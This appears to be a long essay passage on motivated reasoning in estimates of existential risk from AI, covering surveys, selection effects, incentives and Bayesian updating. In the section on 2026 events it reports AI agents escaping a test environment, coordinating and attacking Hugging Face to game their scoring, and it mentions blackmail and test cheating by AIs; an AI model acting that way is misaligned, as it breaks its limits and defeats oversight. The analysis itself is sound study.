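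Organisers could give out some of the tickets by lottery and question both winners and losers the day before and the day after. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, they would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Losing the lottery would be hard on people who travel from Paris or Berlin for the event. The organisers could instead let everyone attend and choose at random who answers beforehand and who afterwards. But estimates differ much more between people than one person's estimate changes overnight. If estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, that design would need about 560 people in each group, more than the theatre holds.

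The survey should also ask about a danger that the ceremony never mentions, such as an asteroid strike. If people's estimates of the asteroid risk rose as much as their estimates of the AI risk, the darkness and the sad songs probably made every disaster seem more likely. If only the AI estimates rose, the organisers could check what people thought they had learned about AI that evening and whether it was true.

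## Checking estimates of existential risk for motivated reasoning

People who have spent their careers on AI disagree widely about how dangerous it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known estimates of the chance of "doom" as of August 2025. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.9%. Their odds differ by a factor of about ten million. At least one of these estimates is badly wrong, but the gap doesn't show which one, or whether a motive contributed to the error.

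People also define doom differently. Some mean only human extinction, and others include humanity's permanent loss of power. Comparisons within a survey are fairer because everyone answers the same question, but the question changes from one survey to the next.

### How far groups differ

The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk work surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in scored tournaments have been unusually accurate),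 who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table also includes a tournament the institute held in 2022.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
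| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |
| Leaders in work on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI experts on the institute's panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some point before 2100 | 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |

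The leaders' median is two and a half times the researchers', but the leaders had to count every risk before 2100, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be a bad outcome.

The researchers were asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 wording that Kestin and Soares quote. People often drop the second half. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says the median researcher gives about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". He may only have been shortening the question for television. To find out whether he is careless only when it makes the risk look larger, a listener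 could check how precisely he quotes figures that make it look small.

The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But these experts counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while the institute's panel considered only the death of a tenth of humanity. The median expert on the institute's panel put the probability of that outcome for 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly.

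Superforecasters do not always give the lower estimate. When the institute asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Yet in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The poll surveyed different people and set no deadline, but an event that destroyed humanity would also meet the institute's threshold of 50 deaths, so some of those who chose "somewhat likely" probably didn't have a high probability in mind.

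Language models aren't neutral judges either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median estimate of 10.0% when they answered the researchers' question, and agreed with one another far more closely than the human experts did. The models probably repeat what they absorbed from their training text, so their answers are not 241 independent estimates.

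### What selection alone can produce

People choose their work partly based on what they already believe. Suppose that of 1,000 AI researchers, 400 put the existential risk from AI at 1%, 400 at 10% and 200 at 50%. The more worried a researcher is, the more likely she is to join a safety group, and the less likely she is to join a company trying to build powerful AI as fast as it can.

| Estimate of the risk | All researchers | Join the safety group | Join the company |
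|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 2 | 40 |
| 10% | 400 | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Median estimate | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Mean estimate | 14% | 36% | 5% |

The safety group's median is fifty times the company's, although nobody in the example has reasoned badly or changed their mind. In practice, estimates may well shift after people join, because they hear good arguments, want to fit in or grow attached to the work. A survey of current staff can't separate these causes from selection. That would require asking people for their estimates before they take the job and again some years later.

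Critics of the February survey pointed to this kind of selection. One complained that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended essays by the most prominent supporters of those ideas, and then reported the answers as the views of leaders in the field. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Kestin and Soares also suspect that self-selection explains much of the gap between their Harvard audience and AI researchers.

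A survey of a whole profession has the same problem if most people don't reply. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in 2024, and only about 10% replied. Of those who gave an estimate, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers this worried were twice as likely as others to reply, their true share would be 34%. The survey probably also missed many researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Nobody knows whether this made the 51% figure too high or too low.

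Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the earlier survey, from 2023. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Answers can also depend heavily on a question's wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their median answer for automating every occupation was 2098. The two questions sound almost alike, and the survey team couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. If two surveys about extinction word their questions differently, the wording could explain a five-point difference without any psychological cause.

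Superforecasters are also an unusual group, because they earn the title by predicting events over months or a few years. The world mostly stays the same over such periods, so a habit of doubting dramatic change makes their forecasts more accurate. That habit may also be right for extinction, but their record can't confirm this because a correct forecast of extinction could never be scored.

### Motives in both directions

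The AI safety community is small and close-knit. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes, for example, that two of its most influential members, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married. A member who decided that the danger was slight might lose colleagues, friends and the purpose of her work. An employee of an AI company might have to give up much the same things, plus shares in the company, if he decided that the danger was grave.

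| What a person has at stake | How it may favour a high estimate | How it may favour a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Donors pay for safety work while they take the danger seriously | Shares in an AI company may fall if governments restrict it |
| Purpose | Preventing extinction makes a job feel important | So does building something that might cure diseases |
| Friends | Colleagues at a safety group share the fear | Colleagues at a start-up share the excitement |
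| Reputation | Years of public warnings | Years of publicly dismissing the warnings |
| Feelings | Expecting the worst guards against disappointment | Dread makes reassurance attractive |

Motives can also pull one person in opposite directions. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and ends in disaster. In the autumn of 2026, he said that this "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". If he is right, the forecast that made him famous will be confirmed, but something he dreads will happen.

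Safety researchers inside AI companies have even more complicated motives, since a company pays them to work on the danger it may be creating. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees in 2026, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes their answers. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. He puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

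Nanda has a motive to believe that his work helps, because the belief lets him keep both his job and a clear conscience. He may also have excellent reasons for it. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show which views exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

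The experiments give little support for assuming that the side with more money at stake is more biased. A much larger loss hardly increased the bias that Engelmann and colleagues measured, and an imaginary theory was enough to create some attachment in the experiment with the Niffites. A blogger with no income from the subject could be as attached to his view as a founder with a billion dollars in shares.

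### When people seem to speak against their own interest

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to call for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. Both run companies that earn money by building more powerful AI, so the call might seem more credible than if a campaigner had made it.

One reading is that Amodei is sincerely afraid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* had listed his risk estimate as 10–25% a year earlier, so at least the worry was not invented for the occasion. Another is that a company near the front of a race benefits if every company slows down together and keeps its place. Some sceptics make the related charge that regulation could favour large companies over smaller competitors. A third reading is that the warnings are good advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies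 that it is powerful.

The essay alone does little to separate these readings. A sincere man who thought a less careful rival would overtake him would ask for a joint slowdown, and so would a schemer who wanted to protect his lead. They would behave differently if they had to slow down alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half, thinks Amodei's proposal falls short. In his view, the companies exaggerate the extent to which their problem is purely one of coordination, and any of them could stop.

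Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as insisting that the fear is "not a marketing stunt". He adds that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. If that is true, their public statements understate their worry, whereas advertising would exaggerate it. But outsiders have only his word for the private conversations.

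That July, 1,171 employees of the leading companies had already signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Each signer risked little, because they asked only for the tools that would make a pause possible, not for a pause, and a company can hardly dismiss a thousand people at once. John Schulman, a chief scientist who signed, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. The signatures show colleagues where each person stands but give outsiders no new evidence about the danger.

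Coxon showed that he is sincere by resigning, as the neighbour did by selling his house below the dam. He has seen unreleased systems, so his belief may deserve more weight than a stranger's, but his resignation doesn't tell us what he saw.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Suppose a reader gives some danger a 10% probability, and then a respected expert says the danger is real. She thinks he would be four times as likely to say this if it were real than if it weren't, so she raises her estimate to 31%. She then learns that his salary depends on the danger, and decides he would have said the same thing whatever the truth. His statement now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she should return to 10%. She has no reason to go lower, because his motive is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

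His motive discredits his estimate even less if he gave an argument, because she can check a calculation or a published experiment without trusting him. The motive is still a reason to look for what he left out, since somebody who wants a conclusion may show her only the studies that support it.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit used both kinds of criticism against Mechanize, a company whose founders want AI to automate human work as soon as possible. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he called one of the company's posts an example of how "smart people do evil things" and then find clever justifications for them. He also made the specific objection that the post treats the course of technology as inevitable and ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at coordinating and choose a different course.

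The objection would be just as strong or as weak if Mechanize were a charity. The remark about justifications depends on an account of how the founders came to their views. Others disputed that account because the founders seemed to hold similar opinions before they started the company. Kulveit thought that one founder, Matthew Barnett, had noticeably changed his position, and Barnett replied that Kulveit was inferring too large a change from an old comment. Even if the views came first, Barnett may have become more attached to them once he had built a company on them. None of this settles whether humanity can choose which technologies to develop.

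Both sides have motives, so anyone who dismisses one side for having them has to dismiss the other as well. A reader who thinks about the campaigners' careers but never about the companies' shares, or the reverse, may be engaging in motivated reasoning herself.

### Can anyone test a prediction of doom?

Barnett and his co-founders Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more serious charge than bad motives. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that the case in Yudkowsky and Soares' book cannot be tested. According to the book, an AI trained by current methods will acquire strange goals of its own and, once strong enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory predicts nothing definite about weaker systems, so no observation before the disaster could count against it.

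Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection and argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting a coworker who brings cookies to the office. Someone might share food for many reasons, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should take that possibility seriously without specific evidence. They call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book closer to theology than to science.

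One defender, S.K., notes in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them. A model with hostile goals would therefore gain nothing by acting on them yet, so good behaviour today is roughly what we would expect under either theory. Another defender, commenting on the essay, argues that some dangers follow logically from what a very capable system could do, so it makes no sense to demand that weak systems display them first. The commenter also complains that when researchers do produce the bad behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial.

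Others say that the charge of untestability applies equally to both sides. If the pessimists and the optimists expect the same observations until the last moment, neither theory can be tested against the other before then. One defender compares the dispute to an argument about a dog in a burning house. The person who expects the dog to die has predicted a great deal correctly if everyone else thought the fire would go out, but nothing distinctive if his opponent also expects the fire to grow and thinks the dog will somehow be fine.

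*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* concedes that the pessimists' arguments are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. On that view, much of a person's estimate depends on her prior and on whether she trusts theory or experience more. This seems to describe the dispute accurately, but an estimate formed this way can easily be swayed by what she wants to believe.

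#### Counting good and bad behaviour by the same rule

Probability theory offers a stricter test than falsifiability, because evidence can count against a theory without refuting it. Suppose that in a given year of testing, researchers have a 60% chance of finding seriously hostile behaviour if the pessimists are right and a 30% chance if they are wrong. Finding it has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds that the pessimists are right. Not finding it has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and should cut those odds by over 40%. To be consistent, anyone who would raise their estimate after such a finding must also lower it after a year without one.

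Yudkowsky and Soares come close to counting bad behaviour by AIs as evidence for their theory while discounting good behaviour. They treat an AI's friendliness as a noisy signal, but they list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks, and say these look just like what their theory predicts. If bad behaviour supports the theory that strongly, good behaviour should noticeably weaken it. They could argue that companies train hard for friendliness, so AIs would seem friendly whether or not the theory is true. But they would then have to explain why training good enough to hide strange goals so often fails to hide them.

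Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem in reverse. They count friendly behaviour as direct evidence of how AI works, but when AI behaves badly, they answer that the behaviour is rare and resembles human misconduct, since humans invented blackmail and antisemitism. S.K. replies that chatbots have also shown an unexplained fascination with spirals, which doesn't resemble human misconduct, and that human drives in an AI would not be reassuring if they were those of the worst humans.

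Each side appears to give more weight to evidence it welcomes. This may be motivated reasoning, but a strong prior could also lead someone to dismiss friendly behaviour as a pretence. The best protection is for both sides to write down the probabilities they assign to good and bad behaviour before the next round of tests.

#### Offers to bet

One optimist in the discussion of the essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against early transformative AI or its supposed consequences. A pessimist can't collect a bet if everyone is dead, so the optimist has to pay first and get the money back with a bonus if the world survives. The two discussed having the optimist pay $1,000 in 2026 and the pessimist return it with interest in the mid-2030s.

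The optimist wanted $2,560 in 2035 in return for $1,000 now. He assumed that his investments would otherwise grow by 7.5% a year, turning $1,000 into $1,920, and he saw a 25% chance that the other person would fail to pay for ordinary reasons. He put the chance of extinction this century well below 1%, which had almost no effect on the price. A bet like this would therefore be better evidence of how far he trusted a stranger on the internet than of his view of AI. Financial tests are most informative when people hold extreme beliefs and expect the outcome soon, as Harold Camping's followers did.

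### Do the estimates respond to evidence?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring the two sides together through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on particular dangers. For several months they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for doing it well. Individual estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to well over a third. They exchanged millions of words, but the estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters barely moved closer together.

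The institute followed this with a smaller adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree, and published the results in 2024. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

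These small changes don't show that either group was stubborn, since people who have followed a debate for years learn little from hearing it again. The 22 participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the best they found to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. If they were right, perfectly fair people would still disagree almost as much in 2030.

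The two groups' estimates were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage, and whether it would be as complete as extinction. Someone who wanted AI to be harmless would have little reason to estimate a 30% chance that it would eventually cause such severe harm, though a danger centuries away may be easier to admit.

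#### Being wrong about progress is not being wrong about risk

By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had come due for the institute to score them. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. But the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

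An estimate of risk combines how soon powerful AI will arrive with how dangerous it will then be. The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose a woman accepts those figures and, for simplicity, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, her overall estimate should be 2.8%. If she raises that chance to 50% because of the mathematics results, her estimate should rise to 6%.

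She would be ignoring the evidence if she raised her forecast of progress and left the risk at 2.8%. But she would have no reason to raise the risk to the 25% that the leaders gave in February. A person who thinks powerful AI will be easy to control should barely change their estimate. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of the opposite mistake, since the two didn't foresee today's language models or expect them to be so easy to make friendly. A correct forecast about progress is not, by itself, enough reason to trust someone's forecast about danger.

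Between 2023 and 2024, AI researchers' median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but their mean answer rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% if the share who say 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that this share was already between 38% and 51% in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording. Opinion probably shifted somewhat, but much less than the doubling of the median suggests. The two surveys also had different respondents.

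#### The events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They were mainly trying to discover how the test was scored so they could beat it.

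Both sides could claim to have predicted the attack. The pessimists had long said that AI would pursue its goals by means that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and gave "reward hacking", or gaming a test, as an example. The attack is strong evidence that large groups of agents can break out and cooperate in breaking rules, but weaker evidence that they would want to kill anyone.

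Suppose it doubles the odds of an eventual catastrophe. The table shows how people who give it that weight should change their estimates.

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

A journalist who interviewed all three would probably report that events had shaken only the second, although all three had responded equally. The first could truthfully say that she still thought the danger tiny. To compare people's responses, an observer has to compare how their odds changed.

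This is hard to do for 2026, because few people estimated the same risk twice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* listed Christiano at 46% in August 2025. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he had come to see a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. By November he saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He sounds more alarmed and is talking about a much nearer date, but neither of these later statements includes a number to compare with the 46%.

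Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, appeared on the list at 10–20%. In September 2026 he said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and that nobody knows how to estimate it. This might be higher than his earlier figure, since it covers only ten years, or he might have meant roughly the same thing all along. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also gave more than 10% for the next decade, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

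Two polls taken after the attack don't show whether it changed anyone's mind, because neither has a matching earlier survey for comparison. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October, in which 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a figure, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

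News reports can't fill the gap, because people who have become frightened make better stories than people whose views haven't changed since June. Mother Jones reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their view, but it opens with quotations from the most alarmed people in the field. It also notes that most people, even in the safety community, expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away.

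#### A report with the evidence removed

According to Mother Jones, the most influential new evidence that autumn was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying competitors could have used it. One of Anthropic's founders, Sam McCandlish, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

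Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, which needs Anthropic's permission to do such work. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate badly needed more and better evidence. She also says some of the evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year, so she deserves credit for admitting a weakness in evidence that supports her own fears. The sceptic's complaint is reasonable too, provided he would have been equally dissatisfied with a redacted report that found no acceleration.

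The Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished answering in June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the institute asked the same people the same questions again, it could measure how far and in which direction each person's estimates had moved. To find out whether anyone was discounting evidence, it would also need to see how they responded to good news of similar strength, such as an unredacted report showing that AI had stopped speeding up research at Anthropic.

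## How to give unwelcome evidence its full weight

Suppose a woman has warned about AI for years and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%. Next year, researchers will publish a full account of whether AI is still speeding up research at the leading companies. If it isn't, the news will be good for the world but awkward for her. She is more likely to weigh the report fairly if she decides what each possible result would mean before reading it.

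### Before the evidence arrives

She first writes down how likely good news would be if she is right about the danger and how likely it would be if she is wrong. Say she gives it a probability of 0.3 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if it isn't. Good news has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.6, or 1/2, which lowers her odds of a catastrophe from 1:3 to 1:6. Bad news has a ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which raises them from 1:3 to 1.75:3.

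| What the researchers find | How likely she should think this is | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI has stopped speeding up research | 52.5% | 14.3% |
| AI is still speeding up research | 47.5% | 36.8% |

The average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.525 × 14.3% + 0.475 × 36.8% = 25%, which is where she started. Under the standard assumptions that Dorst describes, this average always equals the starting estimate. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong reference page, stresses that the rule covers the size of each change as well as its direction. If she plans to fall to 20% after good news and rise to 40% after bad news, her estimate can move both ways, but the weighted average is 29.5% instead of 25%. Either she should already be more worried, or she has given the good news too little weight.

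Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described an extreme version of this error in 1631. If an accused woman was afraid, her accusers took her fear as proof of guilt. If she was calm, they said witches typically pretend to be innocent. Either inference might persuade someone who heard it alone, but together they show that the accusers had no real test.

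Once the report comes out, the woman can use her notes to measure how much she is discounting the evidence. If the news is good and she still thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely, she has given the news a weight w of only about 0.4. She then has to find a reason she overlooked or lower her estimate to 14%.

She could still cheat by choosing numbers that make good news count for very little. Suppose she gave good news a probability of 0.4 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.5 if it isn't. Good news would then lower her estimate only to 21%, but bad news could raise it only to 29%. She can't weaken one result in advance without weakening the other, so she has less to gain from cheating.

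Scientists do something similar when they register a study's main question and method before collecting data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large American trials on heart disease (cited in MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015, *Nature*). Of the trials published before 2000, 57% reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After that, when researchers had to register the measure in advance, only 8% did. Other things also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, and the study isn't direct evidence about private beliefs.

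The method fails if the prediction is vague. "AI progress slows down" could describe almost any year, so she needs to name the measurement, the date and someone else who will decide what happened. The method also can't cover evidence that nobody foresaw. She may sometimes have a good reason to change her numbers afterwards, for example if the company removes the most important data from the report, as Anthropic did with METR's. She should write down the change and ask whether she would have made it if the redacted report had supported her.

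### While reading the evidence

Considering the opposite of what one believes reduces bias more than telling oneself to be fair does. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people judge new evidence about social issues and another on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, people who had to consider the opposite showed less bias than people told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

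A likely reason is that the first instruction gives people something to do. A woman reading a reassuring study of a dam can list reasons the study might be right, or ask whether each fault she finds would have bothered her in an alarming study. If she only tells herself to be fair, she may decide that she already is, because motivated reasoning usually feels fair to the person doing it.

The same exercise helps with an error that doesn't involve wishes. When people hear a number before making an estimate, their estimate tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that this effect was weaker in experts who had listed arguments against the number. This suggests that the exercise works by bringing neglected facts to mind. It should therefore help less when someone has never learned the opposing facts, and it could backfire if she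 struggles to think of any and takes that as proof she was right.

#### Hiding the result

A reader who doesn't know what a study found can't bend her judgement of its method to suit the result. Some physicists apply the same principle to their own data through blind analysis. Robert MacCoun explained to Stanford News (2015) that a computer alters the results the researchers see by adding random noise or a constant error, or by scrambling labels. The researchers decide how to analyse the data without knowing which choices help their theory, and only then see the true results. They may do more analysis afterwards, but they have to report it as "post-blind", and it counts for less.

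The gun control table from the study of motivated numeracy would be easy to blind. An assistant could label the two groups of cities A and B. A reader would see in how many cities of each group crime had risen or fallen, and would decide whether to compare percentages or raw totals. She would learn that the A cities had banned concealed handguns only after making that decision. If she had chosen percentages and now wanted to switch to raw totals, she would know that learning about the ban had prompted the change.

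Blinding can't harm accuracy the way a bad correction can, but there is little proof of how much it helps. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call the evidence that bias affected earlier measurements "at least circumstantial". MacCoun and Perlmutter want researchers to test blinding like any other treatment. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* notes that blind analyses are also harder to design and take longer, and that some scientists resent spending time on fake data. Medical researchers objected that a team that couldn't see its results might miss harm to patients. MacCoun's answer is to have a separate group with full information monitor the patients.

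The main difficulty for an ordinary reader is that headlines and abstracts give away the result. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends blinding to experimental psychologists, says the procedure needs at least two people, one to hide the outcome and one to do the analysis. A reader could have a friend send only the description of a study's method, then write down how much weight the result would deserve, whichever way it came out, before asking for the rest.

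Even careful people who judge methods blind may disagree. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann report in *Nature* that they gave 29 teams of researchers the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Each team chose its own method, and the teams then rated one another's methods without seeing the results. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the other direction to a very large effect.

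No single method was clearly the best. Anyone with a preferred answer could therefore have picked a respectable analysis to support it, and a reader who saw only that analysis would have found little wrong with its method. Blinding would stop the analyst from choosing by result, but the reader still wouldn't know that 28 other teams might have answered differently.

### Paying for accuracy and answering to an audience

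Offering a prize for being right reduces bias less than one might expect. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, larger prizes made people try harder but reduced their bias only where they could get better evidence by counting dots. Zimmermann had more success using prizes to get people to recall bad feedback already in their memory. So a group with £1,000 to spend on its judgement about a dam would probably do better to spend it on a second inspection than on a prize for the best guess.

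Expecting to explain their views can also make people think harder, but whether it does depends heavily on the circumstances. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their views to another participant in a recorded conversation. They either knew nothing about that person's politics or knew that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

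Everyone wrote down their thoughts on each issue, some before they stated a position and some afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who said only that the death penalty was barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that certain crimes deserved it but worried about executing the innocent scored 3.

| Whom people expected to answer to | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written after taking a position |
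|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and could not guess what their listener wanted to hear. If they could guess, they shifted their views towards the listener's. On a scale where 7 is the most liberal, those who wrote their thoughts first averaged 4.8 if they answered to nobody, 5.5 if they expected to meet a liberal and 4.4 if they expected to meet a conservative. Once people had committed themselves, having to answer for their views made their thinking simpler, apparently because they put their effort into defending what they had said.

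These scores measure how people thought, not whether they were right, since a person can see both sides of a question and still give the weaker side too much weight. Even the highest-scoring group averaged about 2, halfway between ignoring the other side and acknowledging it.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Few workplaces meet these conditions. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

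An engineer who has warned about a dam for fifteen years and has to explain a clean inspection to her fellow campaigners meets none of Tetlock's conditions, because she already knows their views and has told them hers. Before telling anyone what she makes of the inspection, she would do better to discuss it with an engineer from another country who has never commented on the dam.

Writing down an estimate in advance seems fairly safe if she keeps it private. It is a kind of commitment, but people in the experiment who took a position confidentially went on to think in about as complex a way as those who had not yet taken one. If she publishes anything, it should include the result that would lower her estimate, so that people can hold her to changing her mind as well as to her warning.

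### Lowering the stake

The remedies so far leave the motive in place. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a way to weaken it in *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), whose title comes from the military advice to leave a surrounded army a way out. Before judging whether an unpleasant idea is true, a person imagines that it is and works out what she would do. She doesn't have to accept the idea to do this. The exercise is meant to make the idea less frightening, so that she can consider the evidence without immediately looking for a way to reject it.

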